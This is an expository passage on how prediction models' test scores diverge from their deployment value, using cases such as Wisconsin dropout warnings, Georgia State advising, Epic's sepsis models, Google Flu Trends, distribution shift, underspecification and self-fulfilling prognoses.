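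Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools need individual scores. They trained one model on all the inputs and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 students not used in training and looked at the 11% that each model rated most likely to drop out. In the full model's group, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group.

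The full model is clearly better at finding future dropouts, but its extra accuracy would not produce more graduates if the available help raised any struggling student's chance of graduating by the same 5 percentage points. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so helping 11% of them would produce about 360 extra graduates a year, whichever model chose them.

This argument assumes that everyone gains equally unless they are almost certain to graduate anyway. If the help instead prevented one in eight dropouts, choosing students with the full model would produce 22% more extra graduates, because 39% of the students it chooses would otherwise drop out, compared with 32% of those chosen by the school-level model. But the school-level model's students had better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help. We can't tell from the Wisconsin data which of these is closer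 to the truth.

School-level targeting also overlooks struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the test students were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But it needs less data and suits measures that help a whole school, such as smaller classes. It works in Wisconsin because dropouts there are so concentrated. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying the lesson to very different places, such as New York City.

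They conclude that Wisconsin can already identify the students who need help, and that its main problem is finding help that works. They cite a randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools in other Midwestern states, which fits this view. After a year, the systems had slightly reduced the number of chronically absent students but had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

### Advising at Georgia State University

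Georgia State University combined predictions with advising in a trial called MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success). Researchers randomly assigned some low-income and first-generation students to specially trained advisers, who each had about 150 students, received alerts when one of them went off track, and contacted students without waiting for them to ask. According to *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, Ithaka S+R's independent evaluation, 68% of these students had graduated after six years, compared with 61% of the control group (964 students in all, P = 0.018).

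Georgia State was the only one of the 11 universities in the trial where graduation rates rose significantly. Across all 10,037 students, 70% of each group graduated. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one university would show a gain as convincing as Georgia State's.

Luck is therefore a possible explanation, but there are reasons to expect a larger effect at Georgia State. It ran the programme for six years, while the others stopped after three. It had better alert tools, and its MAAPS advisers were their students' only advisers. At eight of the universities, students also kept an adviser in their own department, and many preferred to see that adviser.

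The trial mostly measured the effect of more intensive advising and doesn't isolate the value of the predictions, because Georgia State's control group also had advising based on data, only less of it. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university had already cut the number of students per adviser from 700 to 300, and that MAAPS then halved that number.

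The advisers also had information that the software lacked. One arranged classes close together for a student whose health made walking difficult. Schechtman and colleagues tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later results in ways that the university's basic records could not explain. They estimate that advisers plausibly drew on such information for two out of three actions. The test can't prove that the actions helped, because a student who asks for advice on next term's classes, for instance, probably already intends to come back.

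At Georgia State, the group at higher risk appears to have gained more. Among Black students, 70% of those with MAAPS advisers graduated, compared with 55% of the control group. Among other students, the figures were 69% and 68%. Ithaka S+R found this in a follow-up analysis of subgroups, so it is less certain than the overall result. The evaluators suggest that Black students may have benefited partly because they received more advising. Black students averaged 23 recorded contacts and other students 21, which seems too small a difference to explain much of the gap.

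Wisconsin's interval of −2.0 to 11.6 points includes Georgia State's gain of 7, so the results don't show that advising worked in Georgia while warnings failed in Wisconsin.

### A simple alert for sepsis

A warning can be useful without being very accurate. If treating a real case does b units of good and treating a false alarm does h units of harm, acting on a warning is worthwhile when its chance of being right is above h/(b + h). If b is 20 times h, acting on warnings is worthwhile as long as more than one in 21 is right.

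The SCREEN trial tested a simple alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in five Saudi hospitals. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), bases the alert on a rule known as qSOFA. The computer issues an alert if a patient has at least two of three signs within 12 hours: systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, 22 or more breaths a minute, or reduced alertness. The nurse then gets a message to notify a doctor, and the doctor gets one to assess the patient.

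This rule makes many errors. *Sepsis screening tools in resource-limited settings*, a review of studies from low- and middle-income countries, estimates that the rule detects 51% of sepsis cases and correctly gives no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, with an AUC of 0.74. At these rates, if 5% of the patients on a ward had sepsis, about six out of seven alerts would be false. The rule's accuracy in the Saudi hospitals may have been different.

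*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) compared deaths with and without visible sepsis alerts. The alert first ran silently on all 45 wards. Researchers then made it visible to staff on five more wards at a time, in random order. Across all 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (interval 7% to 23%), according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews.

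But the raw death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. The benefit appears only after adjustment for differences between wards and periods. Groups of wards switched on the alerts in turn, so a larger share of the patients with visible alerts were admitted during the pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of them had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. Some adjustment is necessary, but the result depends on how well it separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

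The alerts did change patients' care. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they couldn't. Some harms also became more common, including emergency calls for cardiac arrest, new dialysis, and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on.

If the fall in deaths is real, an alert that misses many cases can save lives when staff respond to it. A more accurate alert might have prevented more deaths or caused fewer unnecessary treatments, but the trial didn't test one. Wards with visible alerts also received training and fortnightly feedback, which may account for some of the effect.

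### Limited places and imperfect responses

People don't always act on a warning, and a service may have too few places for those who do. In an example by Chan and colleagues, a model perfectly ranks 100 people whose benefit from a service ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for the service, or 60% if the service contacts them.

With 40 places, the service should contact the top 60 people, which produces 40 requests on average. With 10 places, allocated at random among those who ask, it should contact only the top 30. If it contacts more people, those with less to gain will take places from those with more to gain.

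The right cut-off therefore depends on capacity, although getting it wrong matters much more when there are 40 places than when there are 10. With 40 places, contacting 60 people instead of 40 raises the total benefit from 21 to 26. With 10 places, contacting 30 people instead of 40 raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1.

Capacity can also affect which model is best. The AUC covers every possible cut-off, but a service uses only a few of them. Chan and colleagues ran a simulation based on sepsis data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. When each model was used at its best cut-off, as many as 22.8% more of the patients who needed care got it with a model whose AUC was 0.806 than with one whose AUC was 0.826. The simulation counts each of these patients equally, so it leaves out differences in how much they benefit.

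### Training for better decisions

Some researchers try to close the gap during training. Decision-focused training minimizes regret instead of prediction error. Regret is the value of the best decision minus the value of the decision that the predictions lead to. For example, if a school has one place and the true benefits are 10 for Ana and 12 for Ben, predictions that lead the school to choose Ana result in a regret of 2.

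| | Prediction for Ana | Prediction for Ben | Average squared error | Student chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 11.2 | 10.8 | 1.44 | Ana | 2 |
| Model Q | 2 | 20 | 64 | Ben | 0 |

Ordinary training selects model P, while decision-focused training selects model Q. In practice, builders train on a smoothed version of regret, because a small change in the predictions usually leaves the decision and its regret unchanged, which gives training no direction for adjusting the model. Chan and colleagues cite Elmachtoub and Grigas, who found that models trained for accuracy can make worse decisions than decision-focused models.

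The example also illustrates the main objection, which is that predictions that are good for one decision can be misleading for another. Suppose the school gets a second place and decides to help any student whose benefit is above 5. Model P would correctly choose both students, but model Q would turn Ana away.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* develops this objection for yes-or-no outcomes. It recommends training a model to give calibrated probabilities, then setting a threshold, like the 10% one for ovarian surgery, based on how bad each kind of mistake is. If that judgment changes, the user can move the threshold without retraining the model.

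Building the costs into training can permanently destroy information. Builders usually add a penalty for complexity, which pulls predictions towards the middle. Patients on opposite sides of the right threshold may then get nearly the same score. The paper proves that keeping the costs out of training is at least as good for any decision, provided that including them would make extra information less valuable to the training process. Common ways of weighting errors can violate that condition. The advice also depends on users applying the threshold correctly. If busy staff can't, a model with the costs built in may lead to better decisions.

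Both approaches depend on predicting the right quantity. Even if its predicted dropout probabilities were perfectly calibrated, a district that ranked students by risk would still give all 100 tutoring places to group A.

### Choosing materials to test

Researchers can seldom check whether choosing different students or patients would have worked better. Materials scientists can check their choices because they can calculate the right answer for every candidate. To find crystals that are stable or nearly so, they use machine-learning models to estimate the energies of possible crystals, then check the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), a much slower calculation based on quantum mechanics.

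*Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value* (Sevi and Laulainen, 2026) measured how many DFT calculations various methods saved while still finding 90% or 95% of the nearly stable crystals. The main test had 1,147 crystals in 15 chemical systems, which are groups of crystals made from the same elements.

They first spent ten DFT calculations per system on correcting the models' predictions. Adding the same correction to every crystal in a system raised the share of all pairs ranked correctly by about 1.5 points. It didn't change the selection, because the selection compared crystals only within a system, where the order stayed the same. A separate correction for each chemical element raised the share by more than 3 points but made the selection worse, reducing the savings at the 95% target by 2.2 or 3.3 points, depending on the model.

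Sevi and Laulainen also used DFT calculations to test which of two models was more accurate in each system. Larger tests raised their chance of picking the more accurate model from 67% to 95%. But the tests used up the calculations they were meant to save, so the savings fell from 0.3 to 35.9 points below those from using one model throughout.

When the models ranked crystals by formation energy, the usual measure, relying on even free and perfect knowledge of which model ordered the most pairs correctly would have reduced the savings by 3.7 points. Pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally, while the selection depends mostly on the few crystals with the lowest energies.

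The study is small and used data whose answers were already known. In a separate test on 250 chemical systems, allocating DFT calculations more selectively made almost no difference to the savings. The largest improvement in savings, 8 to 19 points, came from ranking crystals by their predicted distance from stability instead of their formation energy.

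## Environments that change after training

The gaps described so far would exist even if nothing changed after training, but usually something does. Hospitals change their equipment and routines, lenders take on new kinds of customers, and diseases spread or die out. A held-out test can't measure the effect of such changes, because its examples come from the same source as the training data.

### Three kinds of shift

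Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the cases it meets in use. There are two ways to break down the joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define three kinds of shift by the part that changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
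|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y \| X) | A hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients for younger ones |
| Label shift | P(Y), the frequency of the outcome | P(X \| Y) | An outbreak makes a disease more common, but its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X), the relation between them | P(X) | New guidelines change which patients count as having the disease |

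Under covariate shift, a model that estimates risk correctly for every kind of patient remains correct, although its AUC may fall if the new patients are harder to tell apart. But if the training data contained few patients like the new ones, the model's predictions for them may be little better than guesses. Label shift leaves the ranking of patients intact but makes the probabilities wrong. Under concept shift, predictions go wrong even for kinds of patients that were well represented in the training data. Real changes often combine all three.

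### The same alarm when a disease becomes rarer

Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80% of patients who have a disease (a sensitivity of 0.8) and raises none for 90% of those who don't (a specificity of 0.9). The table shows what happens among 1,000 patients if the disease becomes one-tenth as common.

| Prevalence | Patients with the disease | Correct alarms | Patients without it | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
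|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 800 | 80 | 67% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 980 | 98 | 14% |

The AUC is the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on how many patients are in each group. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would not notice that its staff had gone from one false alarm for every two correct alarms to six false alarms for every correct one.

If the shift is purely a label shift, the model's probabilities are easy to repair. The odds of each prediction need to change by the same factor as the overall odds of the disease:

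new odds = old odds × (0.02/0.98) / (0.20/0.80) ≈ old odds × 0.082.

A predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1) becomes 7.5%. The hospital needs to know only the old and new prevalence.

Guan and colleagues describe seven models for predicting acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models ranked patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities moved away from the observed rates. A single correction factor would not have fixed the probabilities, because both the frequency of kidney injury and its relationship to the inputs had changed.

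### Models that tie on the test and then diverge

Two models with the same held-out score can react differently to the same shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on the held-out test. Which model a builder gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values.

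Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore reveal this growth rate but not β or D separately. To use invented numbers, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the standard equations, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

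In larger models, the differences often come from shortcuts, which are patterns that predict well in the training data for reasons that do not hold in use. One model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on the test. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, where a model without the shortcut would do just as well on the test, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

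To look for underspecification, researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger model that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. They tested both sets on ordinary photographs and on altered ones.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50: average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | Larger model: average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
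|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |

Copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs but differed much more on some of the altered ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its score on altered ones. Still, most of the drop in performance was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered their scores by an average of 56 points, far more than the differences between seeds.

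The medical experiments were closer to actual use. Ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also trained 15 versions of a kidney-injury model on the records of 703,782 American veterans, then shifted the recorded times of day in the test data and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell by different amounts across the versions. After these changes, two versions that differed only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions about different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day scored just as well on the unaltered test data, so the builders could have removed that shortcut without lowering that score.

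Image and language models have improved enormously since 2020, so the figures from these experiments don't show how much today's models vary between training runs. The larger model in the table already performed far better on altered pictures than ResNet-50 did, though its copies still differed from one another. But if two models of any size tie on a test, that test gives no reason to choose one over the other. Shortcuts also remain a problem in hospital data, as the sepsis research of 2026 shows.

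### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. Google built it to match reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically arrived two weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) explains that the builders had picked the best matches among 50 million search terms for only 1,152 data points, so some terms were likely to match by chance. They had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is popular in the flu season. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came at an unusual time of year.

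Google updated its Flu Trends model in 2009. From August 2011, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the 2012–2013 season its estimate reached more than double the CDC's.

Lazer and colleagues suspect that the model overestimated flu for two years because Google had changed its search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. They doubt that the usual explanation, that alarming news reports had led healthy people to search for flu, could account for such a long run of errors. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, which fits the search-engine explanation. But Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders couldn't confirm it. Either way, this was a concept shift, because the same number of searches now meant less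 flu.

A simple projection from the CDC's delayed reports had about a third less error than Google's model. Combining the two gave about half the error of Google's model alone, so the search data contained useful information.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the software that holds the medical records of about half of American patients. In 2018 it released a model that regularly scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but researchers at the University of Michigan found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays.

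The Epic Sepsis Model raised alarms for 18% of hospitalised patients but still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged just 183 patients, 7% of everyone with sepsis, whose doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time and whom an early warning could have helped most.

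There is some evidence that a shift between hospitals affected the model's performance. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two other reasons for the difference between the two AUCs in an interview with Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set its start at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the intervention. Because the two AUCs measure different things, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the change of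 hospital.

Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, and such an input can inflate a score. Suppose doctors order antibiotics for 80% of patients who will meet the criteria for sepsis and for 10% of the others. A model that used only the order would have an AUC of 0.85. If it were tested before doctors ordered any antibiotics, its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports a similar weakness in the real model, based on a study of 77,000 patients. The last figure in the table comes from a viewpoint article, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

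| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before the first evidence that anyone was planning treatment | 0.47 |

A hospital wants a warning before its doctors suspect sepsis. At that stage, the first model was no better than chance.

### The second version at four health systems

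Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is built from many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also changed the label to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Doctors from leading health organisations helped Epic choose it, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. By August 2025, the new version was running in 731 hospitals, though more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

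*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test so far. It covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The model gives a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. For each system, the researchers found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

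| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Visits with sepsis | Correct alarms, counted per visit | Correct alarms, counted per score over the next 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 2% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 2% |

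The new version outperformed the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's threshold. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

The table also contains a real example of the effect of prevalence. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

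A higher AUC at one hospital doesn't necessarily mean that the model works better there. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all visits lasted less than about five hours. Many of these patients were presumably never very ill, and a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis. Including such patients can make a large difference to the AUC. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 across 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, but only 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that AUCs also differ because sepsis that begins outside hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay.

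The 60% figure also overstates the model's performance. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are included, the share of cases the model caught falls to about 42%.

### Counting patients or counting scores

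The last two columns of the table differ so much because they use different definitions of a correct alarm. An alarm is correct in the per-visit count if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay, but in the per-score count only if sepsis follows within four hours. Suppose a patient's score is above the threshold for the whole first day and again for the four hours before sepsis begins on day five. The per-visit count includes this as one correct alarm. In the per-score count, the 96 high scores on the first day are wrong and the last 16 are right, so 14% are correct.

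*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. It used Epic's general version of the model, without local retraining, and a threshold of 25.

| Method | AUC | Correct alarms | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
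| Per score, over the next 8 hours | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The per-patient method used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Tuttle and colleagues object that nobody can choose scores this way in practice, because it requires knowing when sepsis will begin. The method also leaves out false alarms from earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis typically went home within five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.

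Tuttle and colleagues' result is unusually bad, however. Dutta and colleagues also counted individual scores over eight hours, and found an AUC of 0.84. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. The calculation probably matters too, because Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUCs for each hour after admission, so giving higher scores in the first few hours, when most sepsis begins, did not raise the model's AUC.

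The right method depends on what the hospital does with an alarm. If it puts flagged patients on a list for closer attention during their stay, the per-visit figures are a reasonable guide. If every high score interrupts a nurse, the per-score figures are closer to what the nurse will experience.

Many hospitals mute repeated alarms. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alarm, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later ones that would have been correct.

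The AUC also depends on how sepsis is defined. Using the same scores for the same patients, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality rules. A hospital could accurately report any of these as the model's AUC. None of the three studies from 2026 measured whether the alarms saved lives.

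### Clinical judgement as a shortcut

Data leakage means using information that wasn't available at the time of the prediction, such as a diagnosis code entered at discharge. Builders can catch it by checking the times in the records. An antibiotic order isn't leakage in this sense, because it was already in the record when the model made its prediction. But Yang and colleagues point out that such an input can pass every check for leakage and still be useless for early warning, because it appears only after a doctor suspects the condition.

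Models can learn a lot from what doctors do. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which models using only administrative data and records of the care team's actions came close to published results for models that used the full record, including laboratory results, vital signs and clinical notes. Such a model may be fine for planning beds, but its accuracy is poor evidence that it detects problems before the staff do, and it may also fail at a hospital where doctors order tests differently.

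Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide in advance which recorded event will count as the first sign of suspicion, test the model only on earlier scores, and repeat the test with other plausible events. By this standard, the second Epic model is much better than the first. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used to check for sepsis), the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no loss for Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before antibiotic or culture orders, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Precision rose at the same time, which suggests that this cut-off also changed which patients were compared, so the missing judgement can't explain the whole fall.

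Even this test can't show that the model detected a problem before the doctors did. A worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure more often before anyone orders anything, and those extra readings also go into the record.

The label also depends on what doctors do. To count as sepsis in these studies, a case needed orders for both a culture and antibiotics. A correct alarm for a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would therefore count as a false alarm. Staff at the four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues could see the alarms, which may have prompted some of the orders that defined the cases. The researchers found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis, which makes a large effect less likely. The alarms in the other two studies were silent, and the per-patient AUCs were similar.

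For stronger claims, Yang and colleagues propose that independent reviewers see only what the record contained at a given moment and judge whether the patient had already departed from the expected course. Because this takes time, they would let hospitals review a sample of patients.

### What monitoring and retraining can repair

Drift detection means checking for shifts while a model is in use. Guan and colleagues describe two main approaches. If outcomes are available, a hospital can compare the model's recent performance with its original test result and issue an alert when performance falls by more than a set amount. If outcomes aren't available, the hospital can compare recent inputs or predictions with older ones, using a statistical measure of the difference between two distributions.

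Predictions alone can reveal a lot if the type of shift is known. In the example with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the share of patients who trigger an alarm is

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π),

where π is the prevalence. When the prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, this share falls from 24% to 11.4%. A hospital that noticed the fall could solve for π, get 2%, and correct every probability without waiting for a single diagnosis.

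But the calculation assumes a label shift. Alarms might instead have become rarer because the hospital started seeing younger patients, while the risk for each kind of patient stayed the same. In that case the original probabilities would still be right, and the correction would make them wrong. The alarm rate is the same in both cases, so someone has to find out what changed.

This kind of monitoring cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of inputs stays the same and the predictions depend only on the inputs. The shift can be detected only once outcomes arrive. For Google Flu Trends, outcomes arrived every week, and one week's error helped to predict the next week's. Lazer and colleagues conclude that regular recalibration against CDC data would have removed much of the problem. A model that predicts illness ten years ahead cannot be checked this quickly.

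Retraining on recent records can correct a model for concept shift once enough new outcomes are available. How often a model needs retraining varies. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital records from Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths remained useful for more than a year and then slowly got worse. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in the Epic model over a period of less than six months. Retraining on new patients can also make a model less accurate on rare conditions it used to handle well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

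The benefit of local retraining to the Epic model is harder to judge. All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had retrained it, so the study had no original version for comparison. A version used in Boston without local retraining had a per-patient AUC of 0.86, within the range of the other four, but the patients there were different.

Retraining doesn't fix a bad label or a badly timed input. If Epic had retrained its first model every month on billing codes and antibiotic orders, the model would have kept up with changes in how doctors respond to sepsis, but its alerts would still have come late. Monitoring based on the same labels would not have detected the problem.

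Retraining also doesn't determine which of many equally accurate models a builder gets. Each new version may have the same held-out score as the last but rely on different shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the intended use, such as pictures from an unfamiliar camera or records with the times changed. These tests can expose a specific weakness before it affects patients, but each covers only a change that someone has thought of. In their experiments, a model's result on one stress test was often a poor predictor of its result on another.

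## Predictions that make themselves true or false

A model's predictions can also change the outcomes it was built to predict, because people act on them. Researchers call this performative prediction. It doesn't happen with outcomes such as rain, which forecasts don't affect. A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, as when a bank fails because customers heard a rumour that it would and rushed to withdraw their money. It is self-defeating if acting on it makes the outcome less likely, as when a road stays clear because drivers saw a forecast of heavy traffic and chose another route.

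Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe two hypothetical predictions, one that makes itself true and one that makes itself false. In the first case, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a chance just under 10% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, more of them die, and the records appear to confirm the model. In the second case, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, and the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

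### A harmful model whose AUC rises

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from cancer care to show that a model can harm patients and score better afterwards. A hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones don't respond at all.

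The numbers below are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Survive six months with radiotherapy | Survive six months without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |

When the hospital treated everyone, 110 of the 200 patients survived, or 55%. Under the new policy 90 survive, or 45%.

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who survived and one who died, that the model orders correctly. The model gives all slow-growing tumours one score and all fast-growing tumours a lower one, so it orders a pair correctly if the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one. If both had the same kind of tumour, the pair is a tie and counts as half.

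| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors (slow, fast) | 70, 40 | 70, 20 |
| Deaths (slow, fast) | 30, 60 | 30, 80 |
| All pairs | 110 × 90 = 9,900 | 90 × 110 = 9,900 |
| Correct pairs | 70 × 60 = 4,200 | 70 × 80 = 5,600 |
| Tied pairs | 70 × 30 + 40 × 60 = 4,500 | 70 × 30 + 20 × 80 = 3,700 |
| AUC | (4,200 + 2,250)/9,900 = 0.65 | (5,600 + 1,850)/9,900 = 0.75 |

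Although twenty more patients die, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. If the model predicts survival rates of 40% and 70%, the average squared error also improves, from 0.225 to 0.205.

The hospital could instead have withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 55% with half as many treatments, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.65. The AUC was higher under the policy that killed twenty people, so anyone comparing the two policies by AUC would have preferred that one.

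### When the AUC rises and when patients are harmed

The general result covers a deliberately simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the model's single input each have two possible values. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which is true of just one of the two groups defined by the input. The mix of patients stays the same.

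Under these assumptions, the new policy changes treatment for exactly one group. If doctors used to treat everyone, the group with the lower predictions loses the treatment. If they used to treat no one, the group with the higher predictions gains it. The AUC rises if this change moves the groups' outcomes further apart in the direction the model predicted, and falls if it moves them the other way. So the AUC can't fall if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, and it must fall if treatment makes that outcome less likely in both.

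The new policy harms patients if it takes the treatment away from a group that benefited from it, or gives the treatment to a group that it hurts. Either can happen however accurate the model was on the old records.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using a table that combines the two results to judge a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper evaluation.

| What the model predicts, and who gets the treatment | Treatment before the model | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
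|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival; patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome, such as survival; patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

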